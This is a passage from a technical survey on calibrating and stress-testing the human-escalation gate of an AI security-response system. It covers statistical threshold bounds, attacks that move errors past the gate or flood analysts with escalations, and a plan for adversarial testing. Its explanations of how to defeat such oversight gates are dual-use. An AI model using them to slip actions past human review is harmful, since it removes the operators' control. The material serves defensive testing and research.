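1. Sort the cases by score and take the middle score as the first candidate threshold.
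2. Count the n cases that score at least that much, and the k wrong decisions among them.
3. Compute an upper bound b on the true error rate.
4. If b is below the ceiling, try a lower threshold, which accepts more cases. Otherwise try a higher one.
5. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time, for about log₂ m steps.

The bound in the third step solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

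The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors in n cases if the true error rate is b. With δ = 0.05, b is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time, so the SOC can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most b.

If the threshold is fixed in advance, 4 errors in 1,000 accepted cases give an upper bound of about 0.9% on the error rate, more than twice the observed 0.4%. No errors in 300 cases give a bound of 1%. Simpler formulas give much looser bounds at such low error rates. Hoeffding's inequality, in the form that *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses, gives a bound of 4.7% for the same 4 errors in 1,000.

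These figures no longer hold if the SOC tries many thresholds and keeps the most convenient one, because each extra candidate is another chance for a threshold to pass by luck. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025), which deals with data processing by language models, shows that if one picks the lowest threshold that passes, the risk of missing the target grows with the number of candidates. SGR compensates by dividing δ by the number of search steps. With 2,000 labelled cases there are 11 steps, so δ falls from 0.05 to about 0.0045. Four errors in 1,000 accepted cases then give an upper bound of 1.3% on the error rate, and no errors in 300 give 1.8%. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1%, the SOC would need about 540 accepted cases with no errors.

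Geifman and El-Yaniv's proof sketch for this correction treats each threshold in the search as fixed beforehand, but the algorithm chooses each one after seeing the errors at the previous one. A cleaner method is to list the thresholds before looking at the data and divide δ by the number of thresholds. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) uses this method to audit privacy protections, and the auditor may then choose any threshold on the list. Dividing δ this way loosens the bound only slightly. With 20 thresholds, the bound for 4 errors in 1,000 is still below 1.4%.

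*Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* describes another option, which is to accept a threshold only if it and every stricter candidate pass the test. A SOC would start with a strict threshold and lower it until a candidate fails. The starting threshold would have to let the system accept many cases, because even 100 accepted cases without an error only show that the error rate is below 3%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR's bounds on three image collections, with δ set at 0.001. In all 38 results they report, the error rate on new images was below the bound. The closest was an error rate of 4.96% against a bound of 5.00%.

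SGR uses only the order of the scores, so they don't need to be calibrated. The bound holds even if the scores rank cases poorly, but a poor ranking or a hard task reduces how many cases the system can handle alone. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, a 10% error ceiling let the network classify 60% of new images, while a 2% ceiling let it classify only 21%.

The guarantee requires the labelled cases and the future ones to be independent draws from the same source, which an attacker who picks the inputs can prevent. Even without an attacker, records from the same incident aren't independent. If 300 error-free cases come from only 20 attacks, and the system tends to get all of an attack's records right or all of them wrong, the SOC effectively has 20 independent successes, which give a bound of 14% instead of 1%.

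### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control offers a different kind of guarantee. It limits an average loss, using n labelled cases and no assumption about the distribution except that the labelled and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. For escalation, let ℓᵢ(θ) be 1 if the system would act wrongly on case i at threshold θ, and 0 if it would act correctly or escalate. The method takes the lowest θ for which

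$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\theta) + 1\right) \le \alpha$$

The extra 1 allows for the worst outcome on the next case. With 1,000 labelled cases and α = 1%, the system may make at most 9 unreviewed mistakes on them. This limits mistakes as a share of all cases, so if the system accepts 700 of the 1,000, its selective risk could be 9 in 700, or 1.3%.

Limiting selective risk itself is harder. The proof requires that raising the threshold never increases the loss, but selective risk can increase when a stricter threshold removes a correct decision, as it did in the table of ten cases. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) warns that the guarantee can then fail arbitrarily badly, and proposes a repair that scores a wrong action as 1, a correct action as 0 and an escalation as α. The average score is at most α exactly when the selective risk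 is at most α. The method still works, with a small correction, if the chosen threshold is stable, that is, if removing one labelled case would hardly change the resulting loss.

Angelopoulos tested this on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with 1,000 labelled images and a target of 90% accuracy among accepted images. The estimated correction was 0.006, which raised accuracy from slightly below 90% to slightly above it. Learn-then-Test, a method with a high-probability guarantee like SGR's, was much more conservative, and its results varied more.

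In return for this conservatism, a SOC gets a guarantee that holds with 95% probability for the threshold it actually uses, which is probably what it wants. Conformal risk control keeps the error rate acceptable on average over many possible sets of labelled cases, but a SOC has only one set, and the threshold it derives from that set may be too low. The 95% guarantee is therefore easier to defend after an outage.

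*Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) mentions one variant that selects cases first and then calibrates on the accepted ones, and another that adjusts online as the data drift. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) works with groups of inputs. This could suit a network with both office computers and industrial controllers, because a low overall error rate can hide a high one on the controllers.

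### Setting the threshold by workload

A SOC with too few analysts may have little choice about how many cases to escalate. Suppose it handles 2,000 cases a day and its analysts can review 200. The system must then decide 90% of cases alone, so the threshold goes at the 10th percentile of recent scores. Pugnana and colleagues describe this as the usual way to reach a target coverage. It requires no labels or calibration. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), a fixed rate is suitable when nobody can specify the cost of abstaining precisely and the main limit is how fast people can process the cases.

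Setting the threshold by analyst capacity does not limit the error rate. In the previous section's table of 1,000 cases, a SOC whose analysts could review a fifth of them would set the threshold at 0.7, and 17.6% of the system's own decisions would be wrong. Even the highest-scoring group had an error rate of 12%, so with a cost limit of 2% or a guaranteed ceiling of 5%, the SOC would send every group to a person.

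A workload threshold also implies how many reviews are worth doing to avoid one mistake. If the cases just above the threshold are wrong 6% of the time, the SOC is acting as though avoiding a mistake is worth about 17 reviews. If its managers believe the true figure is 50, they have an argument for hiring analysts or automating fewer kinds of case.

Zhang and colleagues suggest their own workload limit, a "fatigue budget" that caps escalations per analyst in a given period and defers less risky disagreements to later batches. A deferred case still needs a default action. If the system waits, it takes no action on the machine until someone reviews the case, and the SOC should account for the harm that delay could cause.

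### Two triggers at once

C-MADF escalates a case if the ETS is too low or the policy divergence D is too high. To apply the cost rule, a SOC could instead use the ETS, D and the type of action to estimate one calibrated probability that the action is right, and compare it with the limit for that action. A separate divergence trigger would then be worth keeping only for values of D that are rare in the labelled data, where the estimate is unreliable.

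If the SOC keeps both triggers and wants a guaranteed error rate, it has to test them together, because separate tests don't determine the combined error rate. Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases, the ETS trigger alone would accept 900 with 9 errors, and so would the divergence trigger alone. Each meets a 1% ceiling. If they escalate entirely different cases, and all of those decisions were right, the combined system accepts 800 cases with the same 9 errors. Its selective risk is then 1.1%, which exceeds the ceiling. If each trigger instead escalates all the errors that the other accepts, the combined selective risk is zero.

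Choosing two thresholds also means searching more candidates. Ten values for each give 100 pairs, and dividing δ by 100 raises the bound for 4 errors in 1,000 accepted cases from 0.9% to 1.6%. SGR's search doesn't apply directly, because the pairs have no single order from strictest to most lenient. The simplest solution is to choose the pair on one set of labelled cases and test only that pair on a fresh set. The bound is then 0.9% again, but the SOC needs more labels and can use the fresh set only once.

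Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, give a method for choosing and certifying a pair on the same data. It uses one set of cases to train the predictor and score, a second to fix the candidate pairs and targets, and a third to choose and certify the pair. For the chosen pair, it guarantees a maximum selective risk and a minimum coverage simultaneously, and gives a lower bound on the net benefit after subtracting a penalty for abstentions. The minimum coverage rules out a system that meets the risk limit by escalating nearly everything. If no pair qualifies, the method reports that the targets are infeasible, which is more useful to a SOC than a threshold that misses them without warning.

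In Yu and Liu's pair, one threshold shapes the prediction and the other decides whether to abstain, so the pair doesn't exactly match C-MADF's two triggers. Their method should still apply if a case counts as "accepted" only when it passes both triggers. Compared with a standard bound, the method certified up to 22 percentage points more acceptance on one image dataset but had no advantage on another.

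For a SOC limited by workload, many pairs of thresholds produce the same number of escalations, but some leave far more mistakes than others. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) ranks several scores by priority. The first score to cross its threshold determines the system's response, and each response has its own budget. In C-MADF, the system could first check for a high D and escalate those cases, with a budget of 5% of cases. It could then check for a low ETS and gather more evidence, with a budget of 15%. The SOC would set the divergence threshold as strictly as the 5% allows, then the ETS threshold as strictly as the 15% allows among the remaining cases. Joshi and colleagues prove that a refined version of this procedure keeps each response within its budget on average. The budgets don't limit the error rate of the remaining decisions, so the SOC would still have to test the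 final pair of thresholds on labelled cases.

### The middle band

C-MADF acts when the score is high enough, escalates when it is low enough, and gathers more evidence when it falls in between. This middle band adds a third threshold, which costs can help set.

Take the earlier costs of 1 for a review by a perfect analyst and 50 for a wrong action, and a case with a 4% chance of error. Acting now costs 2 on average and escalating costs 1. Suppose that collecting more evidence costs 0.2. With a probability of 70% the evidence is reassuring and the chance of error falls to 1%, so the system acts at an expected cost of 0.5. Otherwise the chance of error rises to 11% and the case goes to an analyst. The expected total is

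$$0.2 + 0.7\times 0.5 + 0.3\times 1 = 0.85$$

Gathering evidence therefore has the lowest expected loss. If the original chance of error were 0.2%, acting at once would be better than gathering evidence, because its expected loss would be only 0.1.

The benefit of gathering more evidence depends on whether that evidence could change the decision, which can't be determined from a low or middling score alone. For the night-time login with a valid password, more logs of the same kind wouldn't help, so the system should escalate immediately. For an alert with a missing network record, fetching the record might resolve the uncertainty. The middle band should therefore also depend on what evidence is still available and how much damage an intruder could do while the system collects it.

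Reassessing cases in the middle band also gives a wrong recommendation several chances to score above the threshold. If the chance is 2% each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of it happening at least once in five attempts is 9.6%. Scores for the same case are probably correlated, which would lower that figure, but testing the threshold on single snapshots would still understate the error rate. A SOC should instead test it by running each labelled incident through the whole reassessment loop.

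The SOC has to repeat these tests when the system changes, because updating the causal graph or retraining the policies can change the scores. If it sets new thresholds every week with 95% confidence, it should allow for two or three failed guarantees a year. At the 99.9% confidence that Geifman and El-Yaniv used, it should allow for about one every 20 years, but the upper bound on the error rate for 4 errors in 1,000 cases would rise from 0.9% to 1.5%.

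## Testing the score against an attacker who shapes the inputs

An attacker who controls some of the telemetry can make future cases differ from the labelled cases used to set the threshold, and can choose differences that help the attack. Zhang and colleagues designed C-MADF with such an attacker in mind, so a test of the ETS can start from their description of that attacker.

### The Shadow-Jitter attacker

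Zhang and colleagues call this attacker Shadow-Jitter. It makes small changes to the logs that look plausible but suggest the wrong causes. In their illustration, altered host and network logs lead a conventional system to mistake harmless activity for data theft. If the telemetry at time t is a list of d numbers, T_t, the agent receives

$$\tilde{T}_t = T_t + \delta_t$$

where δ_t lists the attacker's changes. Four limits define how strong the attacker is.

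| Limit | Symbol | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Size of perturbation | ε | How large the changes in δ_t can be at any moment |
| Channels controlled | κ | The share of the d telemetry channels that the attacker can alter |
| Maximum delay | Δ_max | How out of date the values on those channels can be |
| Poisoned history | ρ | The amount of planted data, relative to the history used to learn the causal graph |

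The attacker also can't silence every sensor at once or change C-MADF's code and settings. The definition leaves open whether the attacker knows the thresholds or can see the scores.

A tester also has to decide whether ε caps the largest single change, the sum of all the changes, or the straight-line distance between the original and altered values. Suppose there are 100 channels, the attacker controls 20 of them, and ε is 0.1. If ε caps the largest change, all 20 values can move by 0.1. If it caps the sum, 20 equal changes can be only 0.005 each. The definition requires all four limits to hold at once but doesn't specify whether a delayed value counts towards ε. This matters because a delay can hide a large change. If a workstation goes from 10 connections a minute to 500, a five-minute delay hides an increase of 490 a minute, which is probably far more than a small ε would allow.

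The paper's result tables include neither values for these limits nor calibration of the ETS under them. The results mention Shadow-Jitter only in a figure caption. According to the caption, under Shadow-Jitter injection C-MADF "maintains high detection with low false positives", with structured human review and strong explainability, while "the baseline AI fails catastrophically". But the text describes the same figure as a visual comparison of the ordinary benchmark results, so it isn't clear that anyone ran a separate attack experiment. Zhang and colleagues monitored false positives "under adversarial perturbation" to decide when to stop training, but they don't report how large the perturbation was or what effect it had. They acknowledge that robustness under sustained poisoning needs further study.

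### What the attacker wants from the gate

One aim of an attacker is wrong agreement, in which both policies favour the same wrong action and the system acts without a human check. An intruder might get both policies to leave a compromised server connected, and a saboteur might get both to isolate a healthy one. The other aim is induced disagreement, in which the attacker makes the policies differ on cases they would otherwise agree on, so that needless escalations lengthen the queue and delay review of the real intrusion.

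In image recognition, small changes to an input can cause a confident error or a correct answer with low confidence. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) describes a slightly altered photograph of a Samoyed dog that a network labelled "Eskimo" with 76% confidence. The paper's own attack has the second effect.

The earlier cost model gives a rough idea of which aim is harder. In that model, the Blue policy isolates a machine when the probability of an intrusion is above 9%, and the Red policy does so only when it is above 80%. If both policies use the same estimate of that probability, the attacker has to change the estimated odds by the following factors.

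| Starting point | To make the policies disagree | To make both choose wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Real intrusion, probability 95% | Cut the odds about 5-fold | Cut the odds 190-fold |
| Harmless case, probability 1% | Raise the odds about 10-fold | Raise the odds about 400-fold |

Disagreement is much easier to cause in both cases. The wide gap between the two policies' thresholds makes wrong agreement harder to cause but disagreement easier, and widening the gap increases both effects. These factors don't translate directly into ε, because a small change to one feature can shift the odds a lot if both policies rely on that feature.

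For wrong agreement, the attacker also has to keep the ETS above its threshold, but this may not be much harder. An intruder who imitates routine administration moves the case closer to states already in the replay buffer, which raises one of the terms in Completeness. The Blue policy may also be decisive and stable on cases that look routine, which would raise terms in Clarity and Confidence.

### Why average accuracy can miss both

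Overall accuracy counts every recommendation equally, including those the system escalates. An attacker can therefore do harm just by changing which recommendations the gate accepts. The numbers in this table are invented. In each row, the system handles 1,000 cases and recommends the right action in 900.

| Invented example | Overall accuracy | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Selective risk | Escalated | Escalated needlessly |
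|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90% | 800 | 16 | 2% | 200 | 116 |
| Wrong agreement | 90% | 800 | 80 | 10% | 200 | 180 |
| Induced disagreement | 90% | 500 | 10 | 2% | 500 | 410 |

In the second row, the attacker causes no new mistakes but moves 64 of the existing 100 from the escalated cases to the accepted ones. This makes selective risk five times as high, but an operator who monitored only accuracy and workload would notice nothing. In the third row, selective risk is unchanged, but analysts receive 500 cases instead of 200, and the system would have been right in 410 of them.

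Averages also hide rare attacks. If an intruder manipulates 10 cases out of 10,000 and the system gets all 10 wrong, accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, even though those 10 may include the only cases that mattered that month.

### Changing the confidence and keeping the prediction

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, showed that the case in the second row of the table can occur almost exactly as described. Their attack makes an image classifier less confident when it is right and more confident when it is wrong. It doesn't change any of the classifier's predictions, so monitoring accuracy alone will not reveal it.

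One target was SelectiveNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv's network that learns to classify and to reject inputs at the same time. The version tested classified 93.54% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. It accepted 77.8% of the images, with an error rate of 0.67% among those. The attacker then changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of the brightness range. With the same share of images accepted, the error rate rose to 7.72% when the attack targeted the part of the network that rejects images, and to 8.29% when it targeted the network's ordinary confidence. Accuracy over all the images stayed at 93.54%.

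These figures imply that the attack moved nearly every mistake into the accepted group. The network misclassifies 6.46% of all images, and the mistakes in the accepted group make up 6.45% of all images (8.29% of 77.8%). Under attack, the gate was worse than no gate, since accepting every image would have lowered the operator's error rate from 8.29% to 6.46%.

Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked an ensemble of five networks that classified 77.61% of ImageNet photographs correctly. In this test the attacker could see only the ensemble's predicted labels, and used substitute networks to plan the attack. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better, was 0.064 before the attack. It rose to 0.291 when the substitutes had different designs from the ensemble's networks and to 0.381 when they had the same design. Ranking the images at random would give about 0.224, so the scores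 under attack ranked them worse than random.

In those tests, the attacker could make changes of up to 5% of the brightness range. With a limit of 0.05%, the AURC rose only to 0.075 or 0.083. Larger ensembles withstood the attack better than smaller ones, and even the smallest did better than a single network. This is mildly encouraging for designs that compare several policies, though C-MADF has only two.

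The attack requires the correct labels, because it has to push confidence in opposite directions for right and wrong predictions. Galil and El-Yaniv see this as an obstacle to large attacks, but it is less of an obstacle for an intruder, who knows which activity is malicious. However, the attacker in their experiment could change every pixel, whereas Shadow-Jitter controls only some of the channels. The experiment therefore shows that attacks on confidence are possible, but not what share of a network's telemetry an attacker would need to control.

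### Later attacks on calibration

Obadinma (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested four attacks that change a model's confidence without changing its predicted label. The attacks lower the confidence, raise it, make it as miscalibrated as possible, or randomise it. They distorted the confidence of two families of image classifier after a small number of queries, and the defences tested had significant limitations.

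*The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended these attacks to graph neural networks, which classify items partly by their connections. A bank might use one to find fraudulent accounts from the transactions between them. The attacker knows everything about the model but can change only the links of the item under attack. On PubMed, a network of citations between medical papers, an attack that lowered confidence raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.055 to 0.135, while one that raised confidence increased it only to 0.062. Both figures are for a model that had been calibrated by temperature scaling, which divides its raw outputs by a single number.

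Accurate models have more room to be underconfident than overconfident. A model that is right 90% of the time can be overconfident by at most 10 percentage points on average. Dang and colleagues show that if an attacker lowers confidence as far as possible without changing the predictions, the ECE equals the accuracy minus 1/K, where K is the number of classes. With 90% accuracy and 18 classes, the number of actions in C-MADF, the ECE would be 0.84. This figure doesn't apply directly to the ETS, which isn't a probability spread over actions. But it suggests that making a system more accurate won't protect it from induced disagreement, and may let an attacker distort its score further. In an example from Dang and colleagues' paper, a fraudster lowers an account's fraud score from 99% to 60%, and the bank has to fall back on slow manual reviews.

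### Evidence from network traffic

*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) tested language models trained to classify network traffic. For each flow, the system returns a set of possible labels, using a threshold chosen so that the set contains the correct label 95% of the time. If the set has exactly one label, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it sends the flow to an analyst.

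Li then randomly altered the features that an attacker can control directly, such as packet counts and durations. On the public dataset CIC-IDS-2018, the sets contained the correct label only 39% of the time with the smaller alterations and 36% with the larger ones. On another dataset, HIKARI-2021, the figures were 85% and 84%. Each test used 300 flows and three random samples. An attacker who chose the alterations carefully could presumably do more damage.

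Setting the threshold on traffic altered in the same way brought the figure back to about 95%. An attacker who could query the model's scores then reduced it by up to 19 percentage points. Attackers who practised on a substitute model left it close to 95%, even when they used the best of 20 attempts. Access to the scores may therefore matter more than the number of attempts. In a SOC, an intruder probably can't read the ETS but can tell whether a machine has gone offline.

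Li altered rows in a table of features, and some of the altered rows may not correspond to traffic that anyone could send. The experiment is still the closest to C-MADF's setting, because it lets the attacker change only certain features and links the result to escalation.

### Attackers who know about the gate

A test that uses only standard attacks can make a gate look better than it is. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), a small study of images of landmines and unexploded bombs, found that two standard attacks caused misclassifications but also raised the model's uncertainty, so a gate would have caught those mistakes. However, *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) found that three strong attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, reduced both its accuracy and its uncertainty on most of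 16 datasets. A gate would tend to accept such errors.

Attackers can also target a model's uncertainty. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) found that small changes to images of handwritten digits substantially shifted the uncertainty of networks designed to represent it. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) found that a model trained to withstand standard attacks did poorly against attacks aimed at its uncertainty. Training the policies to resist attacks that cause wrong actions may therefore not protect the score.

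Malware researchers already distinguish between these kinds of attacker. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) considers a malware detector backed by a second detector that looks for manipulated files. An oblivious attacker tries to fool only the first detector, while an adaptive attacker must also keep the second detector's score below its threshold. An escalation gate has the same role as the second detector. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that detectors that look convincing against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker knows about them, and concludes that tests need both adaptive and standard attacks.

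Raising the threshold may not solve the problem. In *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026), models that read pages containing planted false evidence chose the right action 36.6% of the time, with an average confidence of 76%. Scores stayed close to calibrated in some low-confidence groups but not in the high-confidence ones, and some wrong actions still passed a stricter threshold. Calibration on clean pages did not predict these failures.

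Poisoned training data can distort the score before any case arises. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) describes how a model's owner could train it to be unsure about a chosen group of inputs while keeping its accuracy high, and suggests that manipulated training data could have a similar effect. In C-MADF, poisoned history can also distort the roadmap until it permits only one action at some stage, which forces the policies to agree.

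### Forged confirmations in security testing

*Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (Fujiyama and Shamim, 2026) studies a program that tests other systems for security weaknesses. After each simulated attack, the program decides whether the attack worked, often by checking the target's reply against a fixed rule. An attacker who controls the reply may be able to forge a confirmation, so that the program reports a weakness that isn't there.

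This was possible for 9 of the program's 15 ways of confirming a finding. It depended on whether the decision relied on data that the attacker could write, and the number of conditions in a rule made little difference. Using the attacker's write access as the criterion, Fujiyama and Shamim predicted which of 16 other mechanisms an attacker could forge, before trying any attacks, and were right about all 16. However, they had widened their definition of the attacker after one wrong prediction, and under the original definition they were right about 13.

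The study then compares three policies. The original policy confirms a finding if any one mechanism does. The hardened policy requires confirmation from either one mechanism that the attacker can't forge or two that the attacker can. The third policy uses the same rule as the hardened one but escalates the case to an analyst if only one forgeable mechanism reports a weakness. The study scores each policy on four measures, which have close equivalents in a SOC.

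| Measure | In the study | In a SOC |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Share of forged findings that the policy doesn't confirm | Share of manipulated harmless cases in which the system doesn't disrupt anything on its own |
| Confirmed sensitivity | Share of genuine findings that it confirms | Share of real attacks that the system stops on its own |
| Total recall | Share of genuine findings that it confirms or escalates | Share of real attacks that the system stops or escalates |
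| Attention efficiency | Share of forged findings that it doesn't escalate | Share of manipulated harmless cases that don't reach an analyst |

Higher is better on all four.

| Policy | Robustness | Confirmed sensitivity | Total recall | Attention efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hardened | 100% | 18% | 18% | 100% |
| Hardened with escalation | 100% | 18% | 100% | 3% |

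Hardening cut the rate at which attacks caused wrong confirmations from 97% to 0%, but the program then confirmed only 18% of genuine findings. Escalation brought total recall back to 100% but sent 97% of the attacked cases to an analyst, so an attacker could still flood analysts with reviews.

The third policy confirmed only 18% of the 39 genuine findings, so it must have escalated the other 82%, even though nobody had tampered with them. Fujiyama and Shamim's conclusion that escalations occur only under attack is therefore too favourable. A SOC that copied this design would send most of its real attacks to analysts even when nobody was tampering with the evidence. Fujiyama and Shamim report that the policy escalated none of the clean evidence, but that evidence was 27 cases with no weakness in them, and zero out of 27 is compatible with a true escalation rate of up to about 10%.

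Requiring two forgeable mechanisms resembles C-MADF's reliance on two policies. The requirement stopped every attack in the study, but an attacker who can forge one mechanism may learn to forge two. Fujiyama and Shamim observe that when a rule requires several conditions, the attacker only has to supply the ones that aren't already true. Since Blue and Red share their telemetry, one change to it could satisfy both policies.

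The study is also limited because about 84% of the evidence came from one application, and the program's own mechanisms decided which findings counted as genuine. Shamim works for the company that develops the program, and Fujiyama volunteers there, though they report its defects openly. The protection also fails if the machine being tested is the attacker. This is common in a SOC, where a compromised computer supplies some of the logs about its own behaviour.

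### A test plan for the ETS

To learn how the ETS behaves under attack, a SOC should test it on an isolated copy of the system, with the weights and both thresholds fixed beforehand on clean data. If the testers adjusted the thresholds after seeing the attacks, they would measure a defence that the SOC won't have in a real attack. They should also test against several attackers who know different amounts, because an attacker's knowledge strongly affects the result.

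| Simulated attacker | What the attacker knows | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Only which channels are available | The effect of noise within the limits |
| Oblivious | The policies but not the gate | Whether ordinary attacks trigger escalation |
| Adaptive, actions visible | The design of the gate and what the system does | What a well-informed intruder could achieve |
| Adaptive, scores visible | The policies, both triggers, their thresholds and the scores | The worst case |

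Testers should run each of the two adaptive attackers separately for wrong agreement and induced disagreement, since the two aims push the scores in opposite directions. For wrong agreement, they should start with both real intrusions and harmless cases. The four measures of Fujiyama and Shamim cover only part of this. The robustness measure concerns attackers who fake a problem, while an intruder usually wants to hide one. Fujiyama and Shamim also calculated recall on unaltered genuine findings. A SOC should recalculate total recall on manipulated intrusions to find the share of disguised attacks that the system still stops or escalates.

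The main result should be a set of curves. For each of the four Shadow-Jitter limits, the testers raise that limit from zero while holding the others fixed, and plot selective risk and the escalation rate at each step. If the escalation rate rises while selective risk stays steady, the gate is catching the manipulation but sending more cases for human review. If selective risk rises while the escalation rate stays flat, the attacker is getting past the gate.

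The steps should be close together at the low end because failures can be abrupt. In the security-testing study, one rule went from resisting forgeries to accepting them once the attacker could write about 2% of the reply. Language models judging the same evidence typically failed only when the attacker could write about 50%, but some failed just as suddenly. A test that started at 10% would have missed the point where the rule broke.

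The limits also interact. A perturbation that does nothing on 5% of channels may succeed on 20%, so the testers should try some combinations. For each share of channels, they should look for the most damaging set that an intruder could plausibly control, since a random 10% may not include anything the policies rely on. Testing poisoned history takes longer, because each value of ρ requires learning a new causal graph, rebuilding the roadmap and retraining both policies. A SOC may be able to test only two or three values.

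When the gate escalates most manipulated cases, testers should report both selective risk and the share of all manipulated cases that led to a wrong action without review. Suppose the gate escalates 95 out of 100 manipulated cases and gets 3 of the other 5 wrong. Selective risk is 60%, but only 3% of the manipulated cases led to a wrong action without review. If an intruder can try repeatedly, testers should also count a case as a failure when any attempt succeeds.

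The SOC should report calibration separately for manipulated cases, using a reliability diagram as well as a single number. Suppose 50 cases out of 10,000 are manipulated, and their scores exceed their accuracy by 39 percentage points, as in *Too Fast to Doubt?*. They would add at most about 0.002 to the overall ECE, which is too little to notice. Before measuring calibration, the SOC would need to convert the ETS into a probability of being right, as it would for clean cases, and keep that conversion fixed during the attack.

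A SOC can rule out the worst results with a small number of manipulated cases. If none of 60 independent cases leads to a wrong action without a review, the SOC can be 95% confident that this attack succeeds less than 5% of the time. That conclusion applies only to the attack tested. As Fujiyama and Shamim point out about their own curves, a test with a fixed list of attacks gives a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve, so a more inventive attacker might do better.

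The testers should also repeat the earlier comparison under attack, using the original pair, the Blue policy's margin alone, and two copies of the Blue policy. If the original pair makes fewer unreviewed mistakes than the other two and escalates no more often, the Red policy is making it harder for the attacker to cause wrong agreement. If all three versions fail at about the same limits, the weakness is probably in the telemetry they share, and training another policy on that telemetry is unlikely to help.

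## Defences and guarantees under adversarial inputs

A proof, unlike a test, can cover every attack within stated limits, but only if its assumptions hold in the defended network. Zhang and colleagues prove several results about C-MADF, and learning theorists have studied abstention under attack more generally.

### What C-MADF proves

The main result compares a baseline rule with a gated version that takes a disruptive action only if the baseline would take it and the gate allows it. The gate can only block actions, so it can't raise the rate of needless disruption, even if an attacker has manipulated the harmless cases.

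The gate also can't raise the rate of correct mitigations, and may lower it, because the baseline would have stopped every intrusion that the gated rule stops. A gate that blocked every disruptive action would still satisfy the theorem, since Zhang and colleagues prove no limit on missed attacks.

The theorem also assumes that the gate only removes actions, but C-MADF may not work that way. Its undefined arbitration step chooses between the two policies' proposals. If the Blue policy proposes collecting evidence but the system carries out a Red proposal to block a flow, the system disrupts a flow that the Blue policy alone would have left running.

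A further result limits how much manipulation can raise the rate of needless disruption. It uses total variation distance, which C-MADF can also use for policy divergence, to compare the distributions of harmless telemetry before and after manipulation. This distance, d_TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event, and the bound is

$$F_{\text{gated, attacked}} \le F_{\text{baseline, clean}} + d_{\text{TV}} - r$$

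F is the rate of needless disruption, and r is the share of manipulated harmless cases in which the gate blocks an action that the baseline would have taken. C-MADF's false-positive rate without the Red policy, about 0.21, can serve as the baseline value of F. If the attacker shifts the distribution by 0.30 and r is 0.05, the bound is 0.21 + 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.46, so the theorem would still hold if the system disrupted nearly half of all harmless machines.

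The paper's own results give a tighter bound. The part of the theorem that adds d_TV holds for any decision rule, so it also applies to the complete system, whose false-positive rate on clean data was 1.8%. This bounds the false-positive rate at 0.018 + 0.30, or about 0.32. The guarantee is still weak, although the actual rate could be far lower.

The limits in the Shadow-Jitter definition don't determine d_TV. Suppose a field normally holds whole numbers and the attacker adds 0.001 to every value. The change is tiny, but the original and altered values never coincide, so the distance is 1 and the bound allows any rate. A limit on the share of cases the attacker can alter is more useful. If the attacker can alter at most 5% of harmless cases, d_TV is at most 0.05 and the bound for the complete system is about 0.07.

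Estimating r precisely also takes many cases. Zhang and colleagues give a formula that calculates a lower bound on r by subtracting a margin from the observed share. With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.043, so an observed share of 0.05 would show only that r is at least 0.007. The formula also requires cases drawn from the attacker's distribution, which a SOC can imitate in a test but can't sample in advance.

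Another theorem concerns the roadmap. If each step has at most a probability ρ of violating the true causal order, an investigation of T steps contains at most ρT violations on average, which is 0.4 when ρ is 2% and T is 20. Zhang and colleagues assume the error rate per step, and the theorem only adds it up.

Zhang and colleagues also propose checking that the system eventually escalates whenever policy divergence is high. A system could pass this check and still fail to escalate when its policies agree on a wrong action, because divergence is then low. It could also isolate a machine before alerting a human, since the check only requires that it escalate eventually. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not a worst-case guarantee against arbitrary manipulation.

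### Trading ordinary performance for robustness

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove that more abstention makes a fixed classifier more robust but less useful on ordinary inputs. They define nominal error as the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong or abstains on, and adversarial error as the share of altered inputs that it gets wrong without abstaining. Abstaining on more inputs raises nominal error, because the classifier would have classified some of them correctly, and lowers adversarial error, because it would have misclassified some that were altered.

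One example has two equally common classes and a single measurement x, with densities 1.5e^(−1.5x) and 0.5e^(−0.5x). The attacker makes the classes more alike by changing the rates from 1.5 and 0.5 to 1.2 and 0.7. A classifier that always picks the more likely class is wrong 31% of the time without the attack (nominal error) and 40% of the time under attack (adversarial error). Abstentions count as errors only when there is no attack, so abstaining whenever x is between 0.6 and 1.6 lowers adversarial error to 24% but raises nominal error to 48%.

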